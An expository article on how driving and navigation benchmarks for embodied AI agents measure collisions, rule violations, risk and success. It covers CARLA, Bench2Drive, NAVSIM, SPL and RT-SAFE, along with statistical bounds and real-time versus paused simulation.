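# Measuring harm avoidance and risky behaviour of embodied AI agents in driving and navigation benchmarks

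## What a safety score for a moving agent has to capture

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives its surroundings and moves through them in a body, such as a car, a delivery robot or a simulated version of either. It may be steered by a network trained only to drive or by a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that takes in images and text and here picks the next movement. Researchers compare such agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test situations with fixed scoring rules. A safety score covers people hit, rules broken and risks taken along the way. It is separate from whether the agent arrived, though many benchmarks combine the two into one number.

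Most testing happens in a simulator, a program that computes how vehicles, people and signals behave and what the agent's cameras would show. One test run is called an episode, or a route in driving. On the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving agents that runs on the open-source CARLA simulator, the car under test, called the ego vehicle, starts at a set point and receives a sparse list of waypoints, each with a command such as "turn left". According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, neighbouring waypoints may be hundreds of metres apart, so the agent has to work out how to drive between them from its sensors: at most eight cameras, two laser scanners, four radars, a satellite positioning unit and a few others. The rules forbid the agent to read the simulator's internal state, but the benchmark does read it, so the log of a route can give the identifying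 number of a red light that the car ran and the coordinates where it did so.

### A left turn with five endings

A car turning left at a junction with lights, in a country that drives on the right, has to cross oncoming traffic. Benchmarks routinely test this manoeuvre. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a driving model by trial and error on 44 CARLA routes that include several left turns, with scenario names such as SignalizedJunctionLeftTurn and NonSignalizedJunctionLeftTurnEnterFlow.

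The car can cross cleanly in a wide gap. It can cross so narrowly that the oncoming car reaches the patch of road they share half a second after the turning car has left it. Traffic engineers call this interval post-encroachment time, and at 50 km/h a car travels about 7 metres in half a second. The turning car can also hit the oncoming car. It can run the red light and get across without being hit. Or it can stay at the line and never move.

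### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

A test can produce these endings only if the agent's movements affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, they don't. The agent receives sensor recordings of a human driving through the junction, up to some moment, and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The scorer then compares that path with the one the human took. A common measure is average displacement error, which is the distance between the planned and recorded positions, averaged over all time steps. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes this measure among others. Open-loop scoring takes few resources and needs no simulator.

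Displacement error is also a poor measure of safety in the left turn. Suppose the human let one car pass and pulled out just behind it at 5 m/s. A plan that follows the same arc half a second early or half a second late is about 2.5 metres off throughout, so both have the same displacement error, but the early one may clip the passing car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar problem with comfort, since two paths can be equally close to the human's while one involves needless hard braking. In 2024 most work on end-to-end driving (networks that go straight from sensor data to a planned path) still used replayed logs for evaluation, measuring displacement errors and a collision rate. *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) criticised this practice and introduced its own benchmark on CARLA.

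In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what it sees next. If the car creeps forward, the next camera image shows the junction from the new position, and the oncoming driver may brake. Small errors can therefore grow. A car slightly off the lane centre drifts further with each decision and, in an example from Yang and colleagues, eventually leaves the drivable area. An open-loop test cannot show this, because every recorded frame comes from where the human driver was.

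Some benchmarks lie between the two. *NAVSIM* (2024) starts from recordings of real traffic, takes one plan from the agent and simulates the car following it, using a controller and a simple vehicle model, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. It can therefore score collisions and progress instead of resemblance to the human driver. But the simulation lasts only four seconds and the agent cannot revise its plan, as *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) points out. The oncoming driver also will not brake for the turning car. If an agent would have waited eight seconds and then misjudged the gap, the benchmark records no collision because the simulation ends before the agent turns.

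### Harm, risk, broken rules and failure

Scores for driving and navigation often mix four things that the left turn keeps apart.

Harm means that the ego vehicle touched a person, another vehicle or an object. Risk means that an encounter ended without contact but with little time or distance to spare. Such an encounter is a near miss if the margin fell below a stated threshold, so a crossing with half a second to spare is a near miss under a threshold of one second but not under a threshold of 0.3 seconds. Another common margin is time to collision (TTC), the time until contact if all parties keep their present speed and direction. A broken rule is a breach of traffic law, even if it endangered no one, as when a car runs a red light at an empty junction. Task failure means that the agent did not reach its goal.

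Any of the four can occur without the others. A car waiting lawfully at a stop line may be hit from behind, which is harm even though the car broke no rule. Many benchmarks therefore count only at-fault collisions, those that their rules attribute to the agent. NAVSIM, for example, ignores contact that happens while the ego vehicle is standing still. A car that never moves fails its task, but it may be safe or it may endanger the traffic behind it. CARLA uses the term "infraction" for a recorded event that the benchmark penalises, which covers hitting a pedestrian, running a stop sign and driving much slower than the surrounding cars. Knowing only that an agent had three infractions on a route, a reader cannot tell whether anybody was hurt.

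*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for VLM agents that move through simulated city streets, logs a traffic violation and any resulting collision as two separate events. This is the better practice because researchers can compute a total from separate counts but not the reverse.

Measures of harm and risk also need to be divided by exposure, which is the distance, time or number of encounters over which harm could have occurred. An agent with two collisions in 10 kilometres has 0.2 collisions per kilometre, while an agent with one collision in one kilometre has 1.0, five times the rate despite fewer collisions. CARLA reports infractions per kilometre in its overall results. For left turns, the number of turns attempted is a fairer basis, since a long stretch of empty road would dilute a per-kilometre rate. A car that never moves has no defined collision rate per kilometre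 because it has covered no distance.

### What a success rate records

A pure success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. It counts the clean crossing, the half-second crossing and the run light equally as successes, and the car that never moves as a failure.

Whether a collision lowers the success rate depends on whether the simulator ends the episode when one happens, a detail that has nothing to do with safety policy. In RT-SAFE, a collision with a vehicle ends the episode, so the agent cannot arrive and the success rate falls. CARLA shuts down a route for events such as straying more than 30 metres from it or standing blocked for 180 simulated seconds, but not for collisions. A car that hits another one in CARLA and can still drive may finish the route, and a plain count of arrivals would include it.

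Two agents can have the same success rate even if one drives much less safely. In a hypothetical example, each agent attempts the turn 100 times. Agent A crosses cleanly 90 times and never moves in the other 10. Agent B crosses cleanly 40 times, crosses with half a second to spare 35 times, runs the light 10 times, hits a car and drives on 5 times, and never moves in the other 10. Both complete the turn 90 times, so both have a success rate of 90%.

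The obvious fix is a safe success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal with no recorded safety event. Xu and colleagues report it beside the ordinary success rate, and found agents that nearly always reached the goal but almost never did so safely. In the invented case, agent A keeps its 90% and agent B falls to 75%. These scores depend on which events are recorded. RT-SAFE records collisions, contact with hazards such as oil or water on the ground, and traffic violations, but not near misses, so B's 35 tight crossings would count as safe. Counting them as safety events would lower B's score to 40%, even though its driving is the same.

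### Why indoor navigation left contact out

Researchers who came to embodied agents from indoor navigation inherited a measure with no safety in it at all. In 2018 a working group set out to tidy up a young field in which every team had its own task and its own way of keeping score. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, wanted one summary number that would remain reasonably simple, and they recommended success weighted by path length, or SPL:

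$$\text{SPL} = \text{mean over all episodes of}\;\; S \times \frac{L_{\text{shortest}}}{\max(L_{\text{taken}},\, L_{\text{shortest}})}$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the agent succeeded in the episode and 0 otherwise, $L_{\text{shortest}}$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $L_{\text{taken}}$ is the length of the path the agent took. To succeed, the agent must declare it has finished while close enough to the goal, by default within twice its body width. An agent that succeeds after travelling 12.5 metres when the shortest path is 10 metres scores 0.8 for that episode. An agent that succeeds in half its episodes, each time by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary.

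The formula has no term for contact, so a robot that scrapes along a door frame and arrives after 10 metres still scores the maximum 1.0. Anderson and colleagues did list the number of infractions, such as contact with obstacles, but as the fifth of six additional measures that papers might report. The setting probably explains the low rank. The standard scenarios used models and scans of building interiors where nobody walked about, and the simulated robot in most of them was 20 centimetres wide. Bumping into furniture only lost the robot time, and the open question was whether an agent could find its way in a house it had never seen.

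SPL works against safety once other people move through the scene. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021), a paper concerned with efficiency, notes that SPL favours tight turns around obstacles and does not penalise pausing. If the shortest path is 10 metres and the robot takes 11 to keep well clear of somebody, its score falls to 0.91, but if it brushes past, the score stays at 1.0. Waiting for the person to pass does not lower the score. The car at the junction follows the same arc in the clean crossing, the half-second crossing and the run light, so all three have the same SPL.

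SPL's faults have been widely known for years. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists several, including that SPL penalizes sloppy movement less on long paths than on short ones, but keeps the metric until the field agrees on a replacement. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still calls it a key metric. RT-SAFE also reports SPL, and fairly describes it as a measure of path efficiency.

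### The main benchmark families

Driving benchmarks included collisions and violations in their headline scores, and newer work on robots and VLM agents has moved in the same direction. In the table, social robot navigation refers to the study of robots that move among pedestrians, where both touching someone and coming uncomfortably close count against the robot. Safety-Gymnasium, released in 2023, is a set of tasks for reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial, error and reward. It tracks unsafe events in a separate tally called "cost". A gate is a term multiplied into a score so that one serious violation reduces the whole score sharply or to zero.

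| Benchmark | Agent | World | Safety events recorded | Headline number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | Car driving from sensors, with or without a detailed map | Simulated towns and roads, closed loop | Collisions, red lights, stop signs, failure to yield to emergency vehicles, off-road driving | Driving score: share of the route covered, multiplied by an infraction penalty |
| Bench2Drive | Car under an end-to-end network | CARLA; 220 routes, each built around one difficult scenario | Collisions and traffic violations | Driving score and success rate |
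| nuPlan | Planner that chooses the car's path, without camera simulation | Scenes from 1,282 hours of driving in four cities, closed loop | Collisions, leaving the road, wrong direction, speeding, low TTC | Weighted score with gates |
| NAVSIM | Car that submits one plan | Recorded scenes, four seconds, others do not react | At-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, low TTC; traffic lights and direction in version 2 | Weighted score with gates |
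| Social robot navigation | Mobile robot | Simulated or real spaces with pedestrians | Collisions, intrusion into personal space | No common one; usually success beside several social measures |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Simple simulated robots | Physics simulation with marked hazards and obstacles | Entering hazards, touching or disturbing objects | Two numbers: total reward and total cost |
| RT-SAFE | VLM choosing moves, turns and waits | 36 routes on five simulated city maps | Collisions, ground hazards, traffic violations | Success rate beside safe success rate |

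Risk is covered least. In the driving rows, only nuPlan and NAVSIM measure it, and only as time-to-collision (TTC). CARLA's log for each route has twelve lists of infractions, and all twelve stay empty after the half-second crossing if it breaks no rule.

Two versions of the same benchmark can also classify the same outcome differently. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) lists the components of both NAVSIM scores, and only version 2 includes traffic-light compliance. In version 1, a car that turns left through a red light without coming near anyone therefore loses no points for it.

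Metrics with the same name can measure different things. Bench2Drive's "success rate", as *BLUE* (2026) describes it, counts a route only if the agent completes it within the allotted time and without any traffic violation. An agent that runs a red light therefore fails, whereas it would pass under an indoor benchmark's success rate, which ignores such violations. A car that never moves fails under both, but it still earns credit for comfort in Bench2Drive, which splits each route into one-second pieces and checks acceleration, jerk and turning rate in each. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues observed that a stationary vehicle passes every check for as long as it stays still.

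## Choosing the test situations and the number of runs

A benchmark can only measure failures that its test situations give an agent a chance to commit. PlanT, a planner that receives the exact positions of nearby objects from the simulator instead of camera images, drove as well as an expert program on the first CARLA Leaderboard, although it ignored pedestrians and stop signs. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) attributes this to the benchmark, where slow driving carried no penalty, pedestrians hardly affected a slow car, and an agent could ignore stop signs altogether.

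Sets of recorded drives have similar gaps. According to Jia and colleagues, the car only has to keep going straight in about 75% of the frames in the validation part of nuScenes, a widely used set. A small network given only the car's own motion can therefore plan paths about as close to the human driver's as networks with cameras do. Jia and colleagues trained such a network on Bench2Drive, whose recordings include more turns. Its average error was 3.64 metres, compared with 0.73 metres for the best network with cameras, and in closed loop it completed none of the 220 routes successfully.

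### Long routes and short routes

The 20 public validation routes in CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 average 12.39 kilometres, with around 100 scenarios on each (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*). A scenario is a scripted hazard, such as a parked car pulling out or a pedestrian stepping into the road, so the agent meets one about every 124 metres. Jia and colleagues took the Leaderboard's scenarios, added five of their own to make 44, and built five routes for each in different towns and weather conditions. Each of the 220 routes is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario.

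Their main complaint about long routes was that nearly every agent fails them. In mid-2024, entries on the Leaderboard scored below 10 out of 100. The chance of a violation grows with each hazard on a route. PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert program that reads the simulator's internal state, completes 92.27% of the Bench2Drive routes without a violation. At that rate, if the hazards were independent, it would complete 100 routes in a row without a violation about three times in 10,000. TransFuser++, an agent that combines camera images with a laser scanner, scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive, but two versions of it scored only 5.2 and 5.6 on the Leaderboard and covered less than 12% of the route distance. Length is only part of the reason, because the Leaderboard's secret routes are also in a town where the agent had not trained.

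Scores on long routes also jump about. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent covers 90% of a route on each of three runs and runs no red light, then one, then two. Each red light multiplies the score by 0.7, so the scores are 90, 63 and 44.1, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points. A red light costs just as large a share of the score on a short route, but with 220 routes it moves the average by only about 0.14 points. (On long routes an agent can even gain by stopping early, which is a fault of the scoring formula.)

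Researchers also can't tell from a low score on a long route which hazard the agent cannot handle. Jia and colleagues sort their scenarios into five skills, and the best agent in their first results passed 57% of the traffic-sign routes but only 20% of the overtaking routes. Some of these groups are small. "Give way" has two scenarios with ten routes in total, so a single route can account for a 10-point difference between two agents.

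Short routes can miss the later consequences of a mistake, because every episode starts with the car properly placed in its lane. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw TransFuser++ pass roadworks by moving into the oncoming lane and then stay there, often until it hit someone. A route that ended just after the roadworks would miss the collision. The agents have also seen the Bench2Drive towns during training, which can raise their scores considerably. On the long validation routes, PlanT 2.0 had a normalised driving score of 28.6 when its training data included the test town and 13.4 when the town was left out, although leaving it out also made the data less varied.

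### Altered scenes

An agent that has practised a scenario may have learned to respond to the specific objects in it rather than to the hazard. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for this with 200 CARLA routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and goal, but one contains a standard scenario and the other changes one feature of it. For example, an animal crosses instead of a pedestrian, or a parked car stands at an odd angle. The benchmark has 17 new scenario classes, and its rules forbid training on them.

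For any metric $M$, the benchmark's measure of the change, as *BLUE* gives it, is

$$\text{change} = 100 \times \frac{M_{\text{altered}} - M_{\text{standard}}}{M_{\text{standard}}}$$

SimLingo, a vision-language model that drives with one front camera, passed 79.3% of the standard routes and 55.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms. Across seven learned agents, the average drop was 15.0 percentage points, and the average relative drop was 22.8%. Relative drops can make weak agents look better than they are. Orion, another agent built around a language model, had a relative drop of only 11.5%, but it passed 46.0% of the altered routes, fewer than SimLingo.

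The drop in performance also varies widely with the kind of change, which the average doesn't show. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested the four agents that did best on the standard routes, using a score that combined driving score and success rate. This combined score fell by 7.2% when the agent had to brake for something unfamiliar, by about 34% when it had to steer around something unfamiliar, and by 53.6% when the scene called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road. All four agents failed completely when a wall, usually printed with a photograph of a road, stood across the road. SimLingo collided in 87% of the runs where people were walking along its lane. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, but its score at roadworks fell from perfect to zero when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign remained. The same agents would have shown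 a smaller average drop on a test set with more animals and fewer walls.

### Situations made dangerous on purpose

*Safety2Drive* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 70 test items based on official test rules, from sources such as the ISO 34504 standard and new-car assessment programmes. It also includes tools for making each item more dangerous. These tools can imitate snow, fog, sensor noise and similar problems, using 20 kinds of corruption at five strengths each. They can also attack the agent's perception by slightly altering its input, putting a printed patch or camouflage on an object, or planting a hidden trigger in the training data.

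Li and colleagues' experiments cover much less than this, because they tried the corruptions and attacks only on perception networks, which find cars or lane markings in sensor data. In the item where a pedestrian suddenly crosses, snow cut a camera network's average precision in detecting cars, measured from 0 to 1, from 0.883 to 0.072. This measure did not cover pedestrians, and the network was not steering anything. Detection quality alone does not determine whether a vehicle crashes. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed, while in other scenes it got around a parked car despite misjudging the car's angle.

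Li and colleagues ran complete driving agents on eight of the items, without corruptions or attacks. LMDrive, which uses a VLM, committed no infractions and had the highest average driving score, which they attribute to its understanding of the scene. However, it covered only 2% of the route in both the pedestrian item and the item where a car cuts in. It had probably stopped before it met either hazard, so its lack of infractions there doesn't show how it responds to a pedestrian. The averages also need checking, because LMDrive's eight driving scores average 68.3, not the printed 63.80.

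Designers choose the proportion of hazards in a dangerous test set, so collision rates on it do not predict collision rates on the road. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) state in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, does not weight its test scenarios by how often they occur or use the test to estimate a crash rate.

### When a collision is unavoidable

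No driver could avoid a collision in some dangerous scenes, and in others the outcome depends on reaction time. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian steps out from behind a van 15 metres ahead, and oncoming traffic rules out a swerve. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop, so a driver who brakes instantly stops just in time. A driver who takes one second to react covers 13.9 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 48 km/h. A benchmark needs a reference to decide whether an agent should have avoided this collision.

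The simplest reference is **a scripted expert**, a program such as PDM-Lite. If it passes, the scene is solvable with the information the expert has. Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite to handle the new scenes in *Fail2Drive*, where it passed 97.0% of the standard routes and 95.3% of the altered ones. However, Zimmerlin and colleagues found that PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is about to enter its path even while a parked vehicle hides most of the pedestrian. It could handle the van scene this way, but an agent that relies on cameras could not copy it. When the researchers made the expert brake later, with the pedestrian in clearer view, agents trained on its driving had about a quarter as many pedestrian collisions, while the expert's own collision rate stayed the same.

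A scene is not necessarily impossible because the expert fails it. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed a vending machine partly in the lane at 12 different depths, always leaving a free corridor of at least 2.32 metres. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs, but HiP-AD, a learned agent with six cameras, passed it cleanly in 20 of its 36 runs. A designer who relied on the expert would have discarded these scenes as impossible.

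Bulat and colleagues measure the free corridor and label a variant passable rather than blocked only if the corridor is at least 2.30 metres wide. Their simulated car is 1.84 metres wide, so this leaves room for the mirrors and a small margin. They also load every object into the simulator to see whether it stays put. Of the 23 objects they considered for one set of scenes, seven passed all the calculations but then tipped over, rolled, sank or fell through the road.

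The threshold is still a convention. PlanT 2.0 drove three times through a 2.07-metre gap labelled "blocked" without touching anything. More seriously, the width of a gap doesn't account for time. Geometry can establish that the pedestrian is in the way and that the car should stop, but not that it can stop within 15 metres. For gaps in moving traffic, Bulat and colleagues have to add a timing rule, which they can apply only after the runs, when they know what the traffic did.

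Waymo compares its driving software with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), a model of a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it arises. Kusano and colleagues take the model's response time from data on human drivers, who respond faster when a danger develops quickly. They compare NIEON and the software in the same scenarios, counting both collisions and collisions likely to cause serious injury. The software has to do at least as well as NIEON in each group of related scenarios, but not in every single scenario. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk for the party who had to respond to someone else's action. The remaining 16% roughly indicates how much of that risk even an attentive driver could not prevent.

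NIEON can be too strict a standard in a single scene. The simulation tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever turned out best, whereas a human has to choose one without knowing the result. It also assumes a driver who always watches the road, which no human does. But Waymo sets the response time itself, so it can make the standard stricter or looser. Waymo currently requires faster responses in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists than in those with vehicles. The method covers only conflicts that somebody else starts. It was not designed to catch a car that creates the conflict itself, for example by turning left into a gap that is too small.

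A published driver model can be a poor reference. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) tested one such model using 3,279 lane changes by human drivers. After training on each lane change, the model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases under the same conditions. Even an unsafe agent could look acceptable compared with a reference that drives this badly. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) requires the reference driver to be both careful and competent.

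Benchmark designers can also use a human model to check the scenarios themselves. Kusano and colleagues vary NIEON's response time and check whether its failure rate changes by a statistically significant amount. If slow and fast responders do equally well in a group of scenarios, those scenarios are too easy or too hard to distinguish between drivers, and Waymo adds others. Scenarios with unavoidable collisions can still be worth keeping if the benchmark records impact speed, because hitting someone at 20 km/h is much less harmful than hitting them at 48 km/h.

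### Running the same route again

Even on a well-chosen route, the same agent can get different scores. Simulators use a seed, a number that fixes their random choices, so that researchers can repeat a run, but in CARLA a fixed seed does not make runs fully repeatable. Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same seed, twice from exactly the same command, and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different results, so in this case the agent's failure was repeatable and only its effect on the score varied.

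A difference of 21.5 points on one route changes the average over Bench2Drive's 220 routes by 0.1 points, but it changes the average for a single scenario, which has five routes, by 4.3 points. Repeated runs are therefore much more necessary when comparing agents on a single scenario than on the whole benchmark.

Training also adds variation, since the same method trained twice produces two somewhat different agents. Gerstenecker and colleagues trained PlanT 2.0 with three seeds and tested each trained agent with three more. The standard deviation between the trained agents was 2.9 points around a mean of 28.6 on the long validation routes, and 1.7 points around a mean of 92.4 on the short routes of Bench2Drive. That is about 10% of the mean on the long routes and 2% on the short ones. The two scores are not quite the same measure, but the difference fits the claim that short routes give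 steadier scores.

Many published differences are smaller than this kind of spread. The two TransFuser++ versions that scored 5.2 and 5.6 on the Leaderboard differed in their training data. Zimmerlin and colleagues describe the second as slightly better, but they report only one score for each, so the gap could easily be chance. On Bench2Drive, HiP-AD's success rate is 69.09% and TransFuser++'s is 67.27%, a difference of four routes out of 220. If the routes are treated as independent, each rate has a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points. Jia and colleagues published their original Bench2Drive results without error bars.

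Scores taken from different papers vary even more. Jia and colleagues reported a Bench2Drive driving score of 42.91 for an agent called DriveAdapter in June 2024, while Zimmerlin and colleagues listed 64.22 later that year. The success rates were close, at 30.71% and 33.08%. The gap in driving scores is more likely due to a change in the scoring or set-up than to chance, so a comparison needs to state the benchmark's version as well as its name.

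Results can vary less than this between runs. Waymo repeated its whole simulated test about ten times with the same software, and the 95th percentile of the change in results was 1.5% of the scenarios in a group for collisions and 0.6% for serious injuries.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent completes all 220 routes without a collision. Its collision rate is not necessarily zero, because an agent that collides once in 200 runs would have a fair chance of the same result. If the true probability of a collision is $p$ per run and the runs are independent, the probability of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

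$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 220 runs this gives about 1.4%, or one collision in 74 runs. The approximation $3/n$ is accurate enough for most purposes when $n$ is above about 30.

| Clean independent runs | 95% upper bound on collisions per run |
|---|---|
| 5 (one Bench2Drive scenario) | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 220 (all of Bench2Drive) | 1.4% |
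| 2,995 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row shows why results for single skills need caution. An agent that completes all five routes for one kind of left turn without crashing might still crash in almost half of such turns. Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs with no collisions, or about 4,700 runs if there is one collision.

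Reaching such numbers by repeating the same routes provides less evidence than adding new routes. Three seeds on each of the 220 routes make 660 runs, for which the formula gives a bound of 0.45%, but the three runs of a route share the same road, weather and hazard. If the agent does not recognise a vending machine as an obstacle, it will probably hit the machine with every seed, just as the expert did in all 36 of its runs.

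Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of runs:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per route and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same route. With 660 runs, three per route and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of runs is 254 and the bound is 1.2%, hardly better than with one seed. If the outcomes always agree within a route, the effective number is 220 and the extra runs do not tighten the bound.

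The same problem exists one level up, because the five routes for each Bench2Drive scenario share a script. If an agent's success depended only on the script, there would be just 44 independent situations, and a perfect record would leave an upper bound of 6.6% on the failure rate. The correct bound is somewhere between 1.4% and 6.6%, and researchers can only locate it by checking how often routes with the same script have the same outcome.

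Repeated seeds are still useful for measuring how reliably an agent handles a particular scene, and Bulat and colleagues pool three seeds per variant for this purpose. For a claim about driving in general, new situations are a better use of computing time. Confidence intervals should then come from resampling whole routes or scenario types instead of single runs. Even then, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test, so three thousand clean runs past ordinary roadworks would not bound the failure rate for a wall with a road printed on it.

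### Per episode, per kilometre or per encounter

A collision rate also depends on its unit. For example, an imaginary agent collides in 5% of its encounters with a scripted hazard and always finishes the route. The third row of the table is for 10-kilometre trips on real roads, assuming the agent meets one comparable hazard every 100 kilometres.

| Where it drives | Encounters | Distance | Collisions | Per episode | Per kilometre | Per encounter |
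|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 short routes of 150 m | 220 | 33 km | 11 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 5% |
| 20 long routes of 12.39 km, 100 hazards each | 2,000 | 248 km | 100 | 5 | 0.40 | 5% |
| 1,000 road trips of 10 km | 100 | 10,000 km | 5 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 5% |

The agent's skill is the same in each row, but its rate per episode varies by a factor of 1,000 and its rate per kilometre by a factor of 800. A rate per episode makes sense only for comparing agents on the same routes. Cities and insurers want to know the rate per kilometre, which has to be measured on roads with a realistic mix of hazards or calculated from the rate per encounter and the frequency of each kind of encounter.

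Counts of pedestrians and riders differ a lot between places. Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo found 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians there as in its earlier, more suburban area around Chandler, Arizona. Scooter and skateboard riders passed both close and fast 17 times as often. If encounters rise in proportion to the number of pedestrians, an agent with the same risk per encounter would hit 8 to 9 times as many pedestrians in the denser areas.

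When calculating a rate per encounter, researchers should count an encounter only if the agent came close enough to set off the hazard. Otherwise LMDrive's two stops after 2% of the route would count as encounters it handled safely. An agent's own driving also affects how many encounters it has. A car that follows others too closely gets into more emergencies, and if it brakes well, its collision rate per emergency may look excellent. Reporting the number of encounters per kilometre alongside the collision rate per encounter helps readers identify such an agent.

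## Letting the world move while the agent decides

The number of encounters an agent has depends partly on how long it stays in the street, but many simulators don't count the time it spends computing. They send the agent an image, wait for its decision, and only then advance the world. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SWIFT* that Bench2Drive works this way. *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (2025) notes that many benchmarks for agents built on language models also pause the world while the agent reasons.

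Pausing the simulator while the agent decides matters most for VLMs, which can take seconds or even a minute to answer. In one RT-SAFE example from Xu and colleagues, a model took 5.83 seconds to respond to a pedestrian directly ahead, then chose to wait one second to let the pedestrian pass. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 8 metres in that time, so the pedestrian could have been well out of the way, or touching the robot, before the one-second wait began. In a frozen simulator, the pedestrian would still have been in the same place.

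Freezing the world while the agent decides hides two risks. Something can hit the agent while it computes, and it then acts on an old image. *VLALagBench* (2026), which tests robot arms on moving objects, similarly distinguishes stale observations from idle time.

### How RT-SAFE runs the clock

RT-SAFE sends a delivery agent along 36 routes on five city maps. At each decision, the agent receives a camera image with seven numbered target points, frames from its previous action, and text giving its position, next subgoal and the traffic rules. It then picks one of 16 actions: seven moves of 1 to 4 metres, six turns, or three waits of one to three seconds. It moves at about 2 m/s, so the longest move takes about two seconds.

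Each decision has an inference interval, when the model computes its answer, and an action interval. In real-time mode, the world moves during both. The inference clock starts just before the program calls the planner and stops once the program has processed the full answer, and the agent stands still in the meantime. In static mode, the world moves only during the action interval.

Xu and colleagues tested eight VLMs: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision-Exp, Inkling and Grok 4.6. The benchmark counts its three classes of safety event in different ways:

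- **Collisions** with people, objects, buildings and vehicles. The program reads the simulator's contact counters before and after each interval. It has no general cooldown, so one pedestrian pressing against the robot can add several collisions.
- **Hazards**, meaning trip hazards, oil and water. The program checks only where the agent is after an action, so it can miss a puddle that the agent crossed on the way.
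- **Traffic violations**, meaning entering the road away from a crossing or entering a crossing without a walk signal. Each entry counts once.

An episode ends when the agent arrives, collides with a vehicle, touches a building in three consecutive decisions or uses up its allowance of three decisions per metre of route. Elapsed time does not end an episode. In the hard setting, Grok's inference took roughly 43 minutes per episode, yet its success rate was 97.2%.

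### The same routes with the clock stopped and running

The hard setting uses all the pedestrians, vehicles and other moving actors configured for a route, while the easy one uses 60% of them. Xu and colleagues ran each model on all 36 hard routes in both modes, which gives 288 matched pairs.

Completion was 91.3% in the frozen world and 94.1% in real time, but safe success fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, or from 57 episodes to two. Collisions rose from 3.31 to 40.68 per episode, and 34.31 of those happened during inference. Xu and colleagues call these collisions "passive" because of when they happened, although elsewhere the term can refer to who caused the collision. Collisions during actions also rose, from 3.31 to 6.38 per episode. The agents made more decisions in real time, but these collisions still rose by half per decision, from 0.071 to 0.107.

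Even when the world was paused while the agents decided, about four in five episodes still contained a safety event, and the agents ran into an average of 1.35 ground hazards per episode.

The table gives each model's results in the hard setting. The last column is a rough figure, calculated by multiplying response time by the number of decisions and dividing by the number of contacts during inference.

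| Model | Seconds per decision, real time | Decisions per episode, real time | Collisions, frozen | Collisions, real time | During inference | Seconds of inference per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 7.7 | 55.6 | 2.5 | 29.8 | 21.8 | 20 |
| Sol | 10.2 | 72.9 | 5.4 | 36.8 | 29.3 | 25 |
| Fable | 5.8 | 56.3 | 3.3 | 18.9 | 13.6 | 24 |
| Sonnet | 5.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 20.9 | 12.0 | 24 |
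| Gemini | 12.6 | 69.8 | 2.8 | 33.0 | 27.5 | 32 |
| DeepSeek | 42.8 | 57.3 | 4.0 | 71.0 | 63.5 | 39 |
| Inkling | 31.2 | 43.5 | 1.2 | 36.6 | 34.3 | 40 |
| Grok | 38.2 | 67.5 | 2.7 | 78.4 | 72.6 | 36 |

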